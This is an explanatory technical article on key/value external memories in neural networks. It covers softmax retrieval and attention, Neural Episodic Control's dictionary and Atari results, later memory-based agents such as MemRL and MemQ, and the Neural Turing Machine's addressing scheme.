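# Key/value external memories in neural networks, from the Differentiable Neural Dictionary to the Memory Recall Agent and Dual-Coding Episodic Memory

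## How a key/value memory stores and retrieves

A key/value memory is a store attached to a neural network. Each entry has a key, which is used to find the entry, and a value, which the network retrieves. It is also called a two-column memory because it can be drawn as a table with a column for keys, a column for values, and one row, or slot, for each entry. To read from the memory, the network produces a vector called a query. The memory then returns a mixture of the stored values, made up mostly of those whose keys are most similar to the query.

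Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, count a model that Teuvo Kohonen published in 1972 among the earliest formal models of key/value memory. From 2017 onward, researchers added such memories to networks that play video games, search simulated rooms or apply abstract rules. They reported that these networks learned faster or performed better in situations missing from their training. It is harder to say how much of the benefit comes from storing keys separately from values, because these networks often differ from the comparison networks in other ways too.

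### The network around the memory

Neural networks compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers. An encoder network turns an image, a word or the state of a game into a vector called its embedding, and training tends to give similar embeddings to things that call for similar responses. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, tracked this in a small network that learned facts about plants and animals and represented each plant or animal with eight numbers. After 25 passes through the facts, the vector for oak was closer to canary's than to pine's. After 500 passes, the two trees were closest to each other, as were the two flowers, the two birds and the two fish. Language models use much longer embeddings. GPT-3's have 12,288 numbers, according to *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*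 (2026).

The parameters that change during such training are the network's slow weights. After each example or small batch, a procedure called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. By contrast, one write to an external memory can store a complete new entry.

The controller is the part of the system that produces the queries and uses what the memory returns. It is often an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that processes its input one step at a time and carries a vector from each step to the next, with learned gates that set how much of the vector to keep and how much to overwrite. Because the vector has a fixed size, storing new information can mean overwriting old information, which is one reason to give an LSTM an external memory. In several systems, the controller is part of an agent trained by reward, a program that picks actions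 in a game or simulated room, receives a numerical reward such as the score, and adjusts its weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

### Reading

Suppose the memory holds $N$ entries, with keys $k_1, \dots, k_N$ and values $v_1, \dots, v_N$, and the controller issues a query $q$. The memory computes a similarity score $s_i$ between the query and every key, turns the scores into positive weights $w_i$ that sum to one, and returns the weighted sum $r$ of the values:

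$$s_i = S(q, k_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_j)}, \qquad r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i v_i$$

The softmax function gives the weights. To measure the similarity $S$, many systems use the dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions of two vectors and adds the results. Others use a distance or an angle.

Suppose a memory has three slots whose keys score 2, 1 and 0 against the query. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values in the three slots are 10, 4 and 0, the read returns about 7.6, which is not stored in any slot. This does no harm when the values are estimates of future reward, for example, because an average over similar situations is a sensible guess, but it may do harm when they describe particular objects.

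The read blends the values less when the scores are further apart. Multiplying all three scores by five gives the best match more than 99 percent of the weight, and the read returns 9.96. Gershman and colleagues note that a winner-takes-all read, which returns only the value with the highest score, is ideal when there is no noise, but that small disturbances can cause large errors. If noise raises the second score in the example from 1 to 2.1, the winner-takes-all read drops from 10 to 4, while the softmax read falls from 7.6 to about 6.4. The softmax output also changes smoothly with every key, value and query, so gradient descent can pass an error back through the read and improve the encoder that produced them.

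### Writing

Designs differ more in how they write than in how they read. *Biological learning in key-value memory networks* (Tyulmankov, Fang and colleagues, 2021) lists systems in which a controller learns which slots to overwrite, systems that append each new entry, and systems that write by gradient descent. It adds that good writing strategies can be difficult for the controller to learn.

Their own network uses a simple rule. It fills its slots in order and starts again from the beginning when it runs out. In the test, it had to restore stored patterns from damaged copies in which 60 percent of the entries had been set to zero. It could store about as many patterns as it had slots before accuracy fell below 98 percent, and beyond that point it lost old patterns one by one. A classical Hopfield network, an older type of memory that keeps all its patterns in one shared set of connections,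 stored about 0.14 patterns per unit. The comparison slightly favors the slot network, which has twice as many connections for the same number of units. Each key in this test was identical to its value, so the extra capacity came from giving every pattern its own slot, and a memory with a single column instead of separate keys and values could have had it too.

### Attention is the same operation

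Most readers will have met this read under another name. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, defines attention as a weighted sum of values, with weights that depend on how well a query matches each key:

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are matrices that stack many queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the dimension of each key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the dot products from growing too large when the vectors have many dimensions. Without it, the softmax can put nearly all its weight on one entry, which makes its gradients very small.

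A transformer uses learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from the current vector of each token (a word or part of a word). *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) compares attention to a database. An ordinary database returns a value only if the query equals its key, while attention returns a mixture of values weighted by how similar their keys are to the query.

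What separates attention from an external memory is mainly where the entries come from and how long they last. Attention reads over the current context, and its entries go when the context goes. An external memory can hold on to entries from earlier games or documents, and its designer can choose what to put in each column. (Without the softmax, attention becomes linear attention, which is equivalent to a form of fast weights.)

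### Why keep keys and values apart

A memory could also match the query directly against the stored content, as a Hopfield network does. Gershman and colleagues argue that one vector must then serve two purposes, because finding an entry requires keys that are easy to tell apart, while using it requires a value that preserves the content faithfully. They compare keys to a book's index, which helps a reader find a subject but doesn't explain it.

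A key/value memory stores keys separately from values, so training can shape a key to distinguish similar memories without changing the value. For example, if someone parks in the same garage every day, the memories of Monday and Tuesday are nearly identical, and faithful records of them should be too. But finding today's parking space requires telling the days apart, so a good key would exaggerate the difference in day and ignore what stays the same, such as the concrete pillars.

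Gershman and colleagues built a toy memory whose keys and values were pairs of numbers, set at random and then adjusted by gradient descent. Each entry belonged to one of two classes. When queried with one of its own keys, the memory had to return the vector for that key's class, either (0,1) or (1,0). The keys of the two classes moved into opposite quadrants of the plane, where the dot product separates them well, and the values converged to the class vectors. A version with three classes behaved similarly. Keys and values thus took on different roles when they were free to differ. The experiment did not include a memory that used the same vectors for both, so we can't tell from it whether this freedom improves performance.

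*Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling* (2017) took the same reasoning further. Even with separate keys and values, the value vector in a language model had to serve both for later retrieval and for predicting the next word, so the paper split the model's output vector of 300 numbers into three parts of 100: a key, a value and a part used only for prediction.

In *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, Kayyam, Madan Gopal and Lewis (2026) tested how much separating keys from values matters by training transformers from scratch with the two forced to be equal. In a language model with 300 million parameters, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3.1 percent, and the memory needed for stored keys and values fell by half. On five small tasks, such as sorting or reversing a list of digits, average accuracy was 0.751, against 0.758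 for the standard design. Accuracy was lower when queries were forced to equal keys (0.724), and lowest when one vector served all three roles (0.651). Kayyam and colleagues suggest that keys and values can occupy similar spaces, whereas equal queries and keys make attention symmetric, so the score between two tokens is the same in both directions, which is a handicap when order matters.

This result is evidence against the general claim that memories need separate keys and values to work well, but it may not apply to every external memory. In these transformers, a token's key and value both derive from the same vector, so merging them may lose little. An external memory can pair things of different origin, such as a word and an image, and making the two columns equal would then mean discarding one of them. Whether separate keys and values are needed therefore has to be shown for each system.

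Gershman and colleagues also propose that the brain stores keys in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, and values in the neocortex. An older theory described the hippocampus as an index to content stored elsewhere. *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus* reports that researchers have found activity in the hippocampus of food-caching chickadees that looks like such an index. But the proposal remains a hypothesis, and Gershman and colleagues call the connections they draw "speculative".

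### Slow learning beside fast storage

Another theory from neuroscience, complementary learning systems, explains why an external memory of any kind might help a network. McClelland and colleagues set it out in 1995. In their account, the neocortex learns slowly, through small changes to many connections, and so picks up the structure that many experiences share. The hippocampus stores single events quickly and replays them later, which lets the neocortex absorb them gradually, mixed with other experience.

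If one network learns everything quickly, new learning overwrites old learning, a failure called catastrophic interference. McClelland and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learned a list of word pairs and then a second list that paired the same first words with different second words. After mastering the second list, people could still recall more than half of the first. A neural network trained in the same way lost practically the whole first list before it got a single item of the second right.

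They then ran their own test on the network that had learned about plants and animals. They taught it that a penguin is a bird that swims and cannot fly. When they presented this fact repeatedly on its own, the network learned it quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. When they mixed the penguin in with the old facts, the network took much longer to learn it, but its earlier learning was hardly damaged.

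The theory now holds that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) drew this conclusion in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, which discusses rats that needed weeks to learn six pairings of a flavour with a place. The rats then learned two new pairings in the same arena from one exposure each, and kept them even when experimenters removed the hippocampus two days later. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* cites work implicating the hippocampus in rapid learning of structure as well as single events.

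Kumaran and colleagues draw a parallel with artificial networks, in which slow weights play the part of the neocortex and an episodic memory, an external store of particular experiences, plays the part of the hippocampus. Their argument supports pairing a fast store with a slow learner, but it has no bearing on whether the store should have one column or two.

### What counts as generalisation

The reported benefits of memory include several quite different results. In one possible task, an agent sees an object in a simulated room, waits, and must then return to where the object was.

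- **Faster learning.** The agent reaches a given score after fewer attempts. The test conditions can be the same as in training, so this need not involve generalisation at all.
- **Interpolation.** Training used rooms 4 and 8 metres wide, and the test uses a room of 6 metres.
- **Extrapolation.** The test room is 16 metres wide, or the wait is longer than any in training.
- **Transfer to unseen objects.** Training used balls and chairs, and the test uses a shoe.

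The last three are holdout tests, because the experimenter keeps some sizes, delays or objects out of training. Extrapolation is usually the harder test of scale because its test data lie outside the training range, which makes them out-of-distribution. Unseen objects can also be out-of-distribution, depending on how much they differ from those used in training.

A memory that passes one of these tests may still fail the others. Tyulmankov and colleagues trained the writing rule of a 40-slot network on sequences of 20 to 80 patterns, and the network extrapolated to lengths outside that range. This makes sense because training adjusted only a few numbers, which applied equally to every connection, and a rule for filling the next slot does not depend on how many patterns will follow. But if the encoder gives an unseen shoe nearly the same embedding as a ball, the memory will confuse the two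 however many slots it has.

Comparing a key/value memory model with a plain LSTM can show that adding a memory helps. To show that separating keys from values helps, an experiment must also include a model with the same encoder, controller and number of slots that stores one vector per slot and uses it both for matching and as the output.

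## The Differentiable Neural Dictionary and Neural Episodic Control

The Differentiable Neural Dictionary is a two-column memory in which each key is the embedding of a game screen and each value is a single number, an estimate of the reward still to come. Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Neural Episodic Control* as the memory of an agent that plays Atari video games. They wanted the agent to learn from less play than the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard agent of the time, which by their account needed more than 200 hours to reach scores that a person reaches after two. Their agent, NEC, learned much faster than DQN at first, but an improved version of DQN had overtaken it by the end of the experiment.

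### Q-values

A Q-value is the total reward that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then goes on choosing actions in its usual way. Later rewards count for less. If $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps later and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, then

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s, a\right]$$

NEC uses $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. An agent with accurate Q-values can simply take the action with the highest Q-value.

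DQN computes its Q-values with a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns all over an image. The network takes the screen as input and outputs one Q-value per action, so whatever the agent has learned about the game is in the network's slow weights. Each training update moves a Q-value toward the reward that followed the action plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action. If the agent first finds a reward on its fiftieth move, an update can at first raise only that move's Q-value. A later update can then raise the Q-value of the forty-ninth move, and so on back to the start. The updates also have to be small, because large ones cause catastrophic interference.

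### Looking up a Q-value

NEC keeps DQN's convolutional network but estimates Q-values with an external memory. The network turns the current screen into a vector $h$. Each action has its own dictionary, and the agent queries all of them with $h$. Each dictionary finds the 50 stored keys nearest to $h$ and returns a weighted average of their Q-values. The agent usually takes the action with the highest resulting estimate, but occasionally picks one at random to explore.

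A dictionary can hold 500,000 entries, and comparing the query with every key at every step would be slow. NEC therefore stores the keys in a kd-tree, which repeatedly splits them into smaller groups, one coordinate at a time, so that a search can skip most keys. The search is approximate and may occasionally miss a near neighbour.

The weights in the average come from a function called a kernel, which is large for nearby keys and small for distant ones. If $h_i$ is the key of entry $i$ and $v_i$ its stored Q-value, the dictionary computes

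$$k(h,h_i) = \frac{1}{\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2 + 0.001}, \qquad w_i = \frac{k(h,h_i)}{\sum_j k(h,h_j)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

This is the same weighted sum of values as in the softmax read, but similarity is converted into weight differently. Suppose three neighbours are at squared distances of 0.01, 0.04 and 1 from the query, with stored Q-values of 10, 4 and 0. Their kernel values are about 90.9, 24.4 and 1.0. Dividing by the total of 116.3 gives weights of 0.78, 0.21 and 0.01. The dictionary therefore returns about 8.66, with most of the weight on the nearest entry.

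The constant 0.001 prevents a division by zero when the query equals a stored key. It also limits the score of an exact match to 1,000, so the other entries keep some of the weight. If the other 49 neighbours all lie at a squared distance of 0.1, their scores add up to 485, and they receive about a third of the weight.

Pritzel and colleagues chose this kernel for its heavy tails, which make the weight fall off slowly with distance. This matters when the agent reaches a screen unlike anything in its memory. With neighbours at squared distances of 10, 12 and 14, the inverse-distance kernel gives weights of about 0.39, 0.33 and 0.28. A Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2)$, gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one entry that is only slightly closer than the others. If the stored values are again 10, 4 and 0, the inverse-distance kernel returns about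 5.2 and the Gaussian about 9.1. Because none of the three entries closely matches the new screen, averaging them is safer than relying on one.

The inverse-distance kernel is also less sensitive to the scale of the embeddings. If all the distances in the last example double, the inverse-distance weights stay the same, but the Gaussian puts more than 99.9 percent of the weight on the nearest key. A designer could adjust the Gaussian's width to compensate, but the right width would change if the convolutional network stretched or shrank its embeddings during training.

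### Writing and training

After the agent has acted, the query becomes the key of a new entry in the dictionary of the chosen action. The value is an estimate made from the next 100 rewards and a lookup at the end:

$$Q^{(100)}(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{j=0}^{99} \gamma^{j} r_{t+j} + \gamma^{100} \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+100},a')$$

If the agent receives a reward of 10 after 50 steps and the best Q-value after 100 steps is 20, the stored value is $6.05 + 7.32$, or about 13.4. The agent has to wait 100 steps before it can write the entry, but the reward then reaches all the moves that led up to it at once, whereas DQN would pass it back one move at a time.

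If the key is already in the dictionary, NEC updates its value and adds no second entry. The update moves the old value part of the way to the new estimate:

$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + \alpha\left(Q^{(100)}(s,a) - Q_i\right)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ can be high because changing one entry does not disturb the rest. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, one update moves a stored value of 10 to 12 when the new estimate is 14. Pritzel and colleagues liken these quick changes to fast weights, although the architecture is quite different.

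NEC stores every state it meets and keeps its memory from one game to the next. Some other memories have to learn when to write, which Pritzel and colleagues wanted to avoid because it can take a long time. When a dictionary is full, NEC overwrites the entry that has gone longest without being among a query's nearest neighbours.

The network learns more slowly. Every 16 frames, NEC draws 32 past states from a buffer of the latest 100,000, looks up their Q-values again and compares them with the recorded 100-step estimates. Gradient descent then reduces the squared differences by changing the weights of the convolutional network. It also changes the stored keys and values, at a lower learning rate than $\alpha$. Suppose the recorded estimate for a state is 10, but a neighbour with a value of 4 lowers the lookup result to 8. The gradient raises the neighbour's value a little and moves its key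 and the query apart. Over time, states with similar expected rewards move close together, even when their screens look different.

### Model-free episodic control and other forerunners

NEC grew out of a simpler agent from the same company, DeepMind. In *Model-Free Episodic Control*, Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016) also gave each action a table of states and values, but they trained nothing in it by gradient descent. Each value is the highest total reward the agent has obtained after taking that action in that state. If the agent meets a state that is already in the table, it uses the stored value directly. For a new state, it takes the unweighted average of the values stored for the nearest neighbours, 11 of them in the Atari experiments.

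Since a stored value can never fall, the method suits games in which the same move always has the same result. Suppose a gamble pays 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 10 on average. Once it has paid out, the table stores its value as 100, and the agent will prefer the gamble to a certain reward of 20. Blundell and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also tried storing the latest return instead of the highest, but this did worse in preliminary experiments.

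Each key in this earlier agent consists of 64 numbers computed without using reward. One version uses a random projection, which multiplies the pixels by a fixed matrix of random numbers and roughly preserves the relative distances between screens. Another uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, which Blundell and colleagues trained on a million frames of random play. Both versions initially learned faster than DQN on all five Atari games tested, and the autoencoder did noticeably worse than the random projection only in Frostbite.

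Some of this speed may have come from revisiting identical states. Atari games are deterministic and begin from one of about thirty positions, and between 10 and 60 percent of the agent's lookups, depending on the game, matched a stored state exactly. Blundell and colleagues therefore also tested the agent in three-dimensional mazes, where fewer than 0.1 percent of lookups were exact matches. In the simplest maze, where the agent had to collect apples, it found a good strategy very quickly, although A3C, a popular agent trained by gradient descent, later found a more efficient one. With so few exact matches, the early gain must have come from averaging over similar states.

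Estimating Q-values from stored neighbours predates NEC. Pritzel and colleagues trace the idea to work by Santamaría, Sutton and Ram in 1997, but say that no earlier method of this kind had used reward to learn the space in which neighbours are found. The name "episodic control" goes back to Lengyel and Dayan in 2007. Other work had also combined learned keys with separate values by 2016. Matching networks, by Vinyals and others, classify an example by comparing its embedding with those of a few labelled examples, so the labels serve as the values. Key-Value Memory Networks, by Miller and others, applied separate keys and values to reading documents. Kaiser and others built a layer that averages the values of the most similar keys and updates entries with a moving average, much as NEC does, but they tested it only on supervised tasks.

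### Results on 57 Atari games

Pritzel and colleagues trained NEC separately on each of 57 games and compared it with DQN, several improved versions of DQN, A3C and their own implementation of model-free episodic control with random projections. They tuned NEC's remaining settings on six of the games. To compare results across games, they used human-normalised scores, where 0 percent is the score of random play and 100 percent is the score of a human player. Prioritised Replay, which was the strongest of the other methods in the end, is a version of DQN that trains more often on the experiences it can learn most from. The table gives the median score across the games.

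| Frames seen | Hours of play | DQN | Prioritised Replay | Model-free episodic control | NEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | −0.7% | −2.4% | 12.8% | 16.7% |
| 10 million | 46 | 15.7% | 22.4% | 45.4% | 54.6% |
| 40 million | 185 | 52.7% | 89.0% | 61.9% | 83.3% |

After one million frames, DQN and Prioritised Replay still played no better than random, while NEC had closed a sixth of the gap between random play and the human score. At 20 million frames, NEC had closed 72.0 percent of that gap and Prioritised Replay 38.6 percent, but by 40 million frames Prioritised Replay had overtaken NEC.

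Pritzel and colleagues say that NEC needs an order of magnitude less play than earlier agents. This is about right for DQN early in training, since NEC scored 27.8 percent after 2 million frames and DQN needed 20 million to reach 26.8 percent. The advantage later shrank to about a factor of four, with NEC's score after 10 million frames close to DQN's after 40 million.

NEC does less well on mean scores. It led at 10 million frames with 99.8 percent, but three rivals were ahead at 20 million, and at 40 million NEC's 144.8 percent was lower than every other agent's except model-free episodic control's. A few games with enormous scores can dominate a mean, so the median is the better guide to a typical game. Still, the rivals were doing much better in some games well before the median showed it.

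Blundell and colleagues suggest that episodic agents fall behind partly because, as an agent improves, its games last longer and give it less new experience per hour of play. They add that an agent with a trained network can apply what it has learned to situations far from any it has stored, whereas a dictionary can only average over stored neighbours.

### What produced the faster learning

The experiment shows that NEC uses its data more efficiently, probably because of interpolation. When the agent finds a reward, it writes an entry for each move on the way there, and the next lookup from a similar screen can use those entries. A network that keeps its Q-values in slow weights would need many updates to do the same. But training and testing used the same games, with nothing held out, so the experiment doesn't show whether the memory helps with new objects, longer delays or unfamiliar levels.

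The results also don't show that the dictionary caused the gain. Pritzel and colleagues "speculate" that NEC owes its speed to the combination of the dictionary, the 100-step estimates and the convolutional network, but they did not test NEC with any of these removed. DQN also has the convolutional network, so the dictionary and the estimates are the more likely causes. *Bigger, Better, Faster*, a later paper on Atari agents by Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), cites two studies in which removing multi-step estimates from an improved DQN caused a large drop in performance. But two of the agents compared with NEC, Retrace(λ) and Q*(λ), also passed rewards back over many steps, and their medians after 10 million frames were only 17.3 and 13.0 percent. Multi-step estimates are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, although these agents computed theirs differently.

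Apart from memory, NEC also differs from DQN and A3C in the rewards it trains on. DQN and A3C need rewards clipped to the range from −1 to 1 for stable training, which makes large and small rewards look the same, while NEC trains on the true rewards. In Ms. Pac-Man, for instance, NEC learned to make its enemies vulnerable and attack them for high rewards, while the agents trained on clipped rewards tended to collect the small rewards scattered around the maze. Clipping affects five of the seven games whose learning curves Pritzel and colleagues discuss. In the other two, Pong and Boxing, all rewards already lie within the range, and NEC still learned much faster, although it did not reach a higher final score. Clipping therefore accounts for at most part of NEC's advantage.

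More training per frame can be ruled out. NEC makes one update for every four moves, which is also DQN's rate.

The comparison with model-free episodic control comes closest to isolating the effect of the learned keys. NEC was ahead at every point in the table, and Pritzel and colleagues attribute this to keys that reflect reward. The random projections in model-free episodic control treat all pixels alike, so they can't concentrate on the few that decide the game. In Pong, where the ball is tiny, NEC scored 20.4 and model-free episodic control −20.0, close to the best and worst possible scores. Breakout also has a tiny ball, but there model-free episodic control scored 86.2 and NEC 13.6.

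A better predictor may be how often a game's states repeat. In Q\*bert and Space Invaders, where Blundell and colleagues found exact matches for 60 and 45 percent of states, the agent with random projections scored about 1.7 and 2.0 times as much as NEC. NEC won in Frostbite and River Raid, where only 10 percent matched, and was slightly ahead in Ms. Pac-Man, where 50 percent did. Five games are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern makes sense because an agent that meets the same state again doesn't need a learned measure of similarity. The two agents also differ in neighbour weighting, discount factor and the returns they store, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the keys.

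NEC could hardly work without separate columns for keys and values. A stored Q-value is a single number that many unrelated screens share, so it could not serve as the key. A one-column memory could return only the embedding, which another network would have to convert into a Q-value. Pritzel and colleagues did not test such a version.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks*, showed that an agent can benefit from stored returns without looking up its Q-values. They trained an ordinary DQN and added a table with the best return from each state and action. The table gives the network a second target and is used only during training. After 40 million frames, this agent did better than NEC after the same amount of play and better than DQN after 200 million. Lin and colleagues argue that tables generalise poorly and that a network should learn what they contain.

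Their table uses exact matches only, without averaging over neighbours, and in most games more than 95 percent of lookups succeeded. Episodic memory can therefore speed up learning on Atari without interpolation. As a control, Lin and colleagues also trained an agent whose second target was the return of the current game instead of the best return in the table. This agent did worse in the games they tested, which suggests that the benefit of the memory doesn't come only from using long returns.

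### Faster learners since 2017

Newer agents score far higher than NEC on Atari, and the best known of them do not look up Q-values in a dictionary. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) presented EfficientZero, which learns to predict how a game will unfold and uses the predictions to plan. After two hours of play on each of 26 games, its median score was 116 percent of the human level according to the paper's text and 109 percent according to its results table. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) described a successor that also passed the human level within two hours of play.

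Schwarzer and colleagues' agent, BBF, is closer to DQN. It has a much larger convolutional network, makes eight updates per move instead of DQN's one every four moves, and regularly resets part of its weights to limit the influence of early experience. After two hours of play, its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, was above the human level on the same 26 games. On a wider set of 55 games, BBF roughly matched in two hours what DQN achieves in 256 hours. NEC needed about 46 hours to match DQN's score after 185 hours. The two comparisons use different statistics and slightly different rules, but they leave little doubt that BBF learns many times faster than NEC.

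This weakens one of the arguments for the dictionary. Pritzel and colleagues assumed that slow weights can take in experience only slowly. BBF also learns by gradient descent, but it replays the same experience 32 times as often as DQN, with safeguards against overfitting, and much of the supposed slowness disappears. These results don't show whether a dictionary would make a modern agent learn even faster.

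Work on learning from little play continues. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) averaged the Q-values of five BBF networks and raised the interquartile mean from 84 to 96 percent of the human score. Both figures are below BBF's own result with eight updates per move, because the paper used two to save computing time. Games that demand long exploration remain hard. On ten of these, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) trained an agent that discovers useful sequences of moves, and it reached a median of 69 percent of the human score after 200 million frames. The agent sees only the last few frames, and the paper suggests a longer memory as one way to improve it.

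### Learned utilities for stored experiences

Episodic control has spread to other kinds of agent. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) uses a language model to add semantic information to the agent's representation of each state. *Learning From Failures* (Miao, 2026) reverses the method by storing only failures, in the form of the last steps before a simulated robot fell or crashed. At each step, the robot samples several possible actions, looks up similar situations that ended badly, and prefers actions unlike the ones it took then. Across four simulated bodies and three learning algorithms, this reduced the experience needed by a third on average. Early in training, the humanoid robot stayed up for an average of 829 of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with 431 without the memory.

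Language-model agents usually store texts, such as summaries of how they solved earlier tasks, and retrieve those whose tasks most resemble the current one. But a text from a similar task may contain bad advice, so *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each stored experience a Q-value that estimates how much retrieving it helps the agent.

An entry in MemRL has three parts: an embedding of the task, the experience itself and its utility. Retrieval takes two steps. The system first selects the entries whose task embeddings are most similar to the current task, provided that they pass a minimum similarity. It then ranks these candidates by a mixture of similarity and utility, and places the best few in the language model's input. Afterwards it adjusts the utility of each experience it used, according to the reward $r$ for the task:

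$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r - Q)$$

MemRL updates a Q-value as NEC does for an existing key, but with the reward in place of the 100-step estimate. The language model's weights never change, so all the learning takes place in the memory. NEC's dictionary returns the Q-value itself, whereas MemRL returns text and uses the Q-value, along with the key, to select it. MemRL's memory therefore has a third column for Q-values, in addition to its keys and values.

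Zhang and colleagues froze the memory after training and tested it on new tasks. Across four sets of held-out tasks in programming, operating systems, databases and a simulated household, the average success rate was 70.9 percent without memory, 76.5 percent with retrieval by similarity alone and 79.4 percent with MemRL. Most of the improvement came from having relevant experiences available, and a smaller part from the rest of MemRL's design. The researchers also tested the utilities directly, on operating-system tasks during training. Results were best when similarity and utility had equal weight in the ranking, and worse when either was used alone.

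Like NEC, MemRL depends on having similar tasks to draw on. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions on unrelated subjects, it solved 60.6 percent at least once over ten rounds. A version that could use only its earlier attempts at the same question solved 61.0 percent, so memories of other questions were of little benefit.

*MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) later reported less favourable results for MemRL. It compared MemRL with MemP, an earlier system that stores step-by-step procedures without learned utilities. MemRL was still ahead during training, by 67.3 to 63.7 percent, but on five sets of held-out tasks it averaged 53.2 percent to MemP's 53.7, a difference well within the margin of error. The MemRL and MemQ papers have only the operating-system tasks in common, and MemRL beat MemP on those in both papers. The MemQ results therefore do not refute the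 earlier ones, but the benefit of learned utilities on new tasks looks less certain. Several people worked on both papers, so an independent comparison would be welcome.

Liao and colleagues suspected that MemRL gives credit too narrowly. If one experience helps the agent solve a task, and the record of that solution later helps with another task, MemRL credits only that record. Their system, MemQ, records which entries the agent had retrieved when it created each new one and passes part of the credit back along this chain, with less at each step. It averaged 56.2 percent on the held-out tasks. When only the retrieved entries received credit, the success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points on a set of programming problems and by 4.4 points on a test of calling software functions. On the same programming problems, ranking entries by similarity alone gave 42.9 percent, by utility alone 45.7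 percent, and by a mixture of the two 51.4 percent.

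## The Neural Turing Machine: one memory matrix and learned writing

The Neural Turing Machine's controller learns what to write, where to put it and what to erase, whereas Neural Episodic Control writes to its dictionary by a fixed rule. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) wanted a network that could learn simple procedures, such as copying or sorting a list, from example inputs and correct outputs. They connected a controller to a matrix of 128 slots with 20 numbers each. The name refers to Alan Turing's abstract computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, one position at a time. The neural version reads and writes all slots at once, though most of them usually get a weight close to zero. Because it uses weights over all slots instead of choosing a single one, every operation is differentiable and gradient descent can train the whole system.

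### How the machine chooses a slot

For each read and each write at time step $t$, the machine uses a weighting that assigns a weight $w_t(i)$ to each slot $i$, with the weights summing to one. It computes the weighting in four steps.

It begins with content. The controller emits a query $q_t$, and the machine compares it with every row $M_t(i)$ of the memory by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ranges from −1 to 1. A softmax turns the similarities into weights:

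$$w^c_t(i) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta_t \cos(q_t, M_t(i))\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\beta_t \cos(q_t, M_t(j))\right)}$$

The controller also emits the strength $\beta_t$, which sharpens the weighting. Suppose one of the 128 rows matches the query perfectly and the others have a similarity of 0. The matching row gets only 2 percent of the weight with a strength of 1, but more than 99 percent with a strength of 10.

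Next, a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1 mixes these content weights with the final weighting from the previous time step:

$$w^g_t = g_t\, w^c_t + (1-g_t)\, w_{t-1}$$

The machine moves to the memory location that matches the query when $g_t = 1$ and keeps its previous location, regardless of the query, when $g_t = 0$.

The third step moves the weighting along the memory. The controller emits a small set of shift weights $s_t$, for example for moving back one slot, staying put and moving forward one slot. With $N$ slots numbered from 0 to $N-1$,

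$$\tilde{w}_t(i) = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} w^g_t(j)\, s_t(i-j)$$

The numbering wraps around, so a step forward from the last slot leads to the first. If the shift weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, a weighting that was focused on one slot spreads over three, and after a second such step the middle slot has only 0.66. The last step therefore sharpens the weighting again, with an exponent $\gamma_t \geq 1$:

$$w_t(i) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\,\tilde{w}_t(i)^{\gamma_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \tilde{w}_t(k)^{\gamma_t}$$

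Dividing by $Z_t$ makes the weights sum to one again. With $\gamma_t = 3$, the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 become about 0.002, 0.996 and 0.002.

The shift makes location-based addressing possible, in which the machine finds a slot by its position rather than its content. Graves and colleagues give multiplication as an example of a task that needs this. The variables $x$ and $y$ can take any values, so a program that multiplies them has to retrieve them by location. The machine can also combine the two methods, by finding the start of a block through its content and then shifting to an element inside it.

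### A "key" that is really a query

Graves and colleagues call the vector $q_t$ a "key", but it is a query that the controller emits to search the memory. Unlike the keys in a two-column memory, it is not stored. The memory has no key column, so the machine compares $q_t$ with the content of each row. A read then returns a weighted sum of the same rows, which therefore serve as both keys and values.

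In a one-column memory like this, a content lookup is useful when the query matches only part of a row and the read supplies the rest, or when the controller uses the match to find a position and then shifts to a neighbouring slot.

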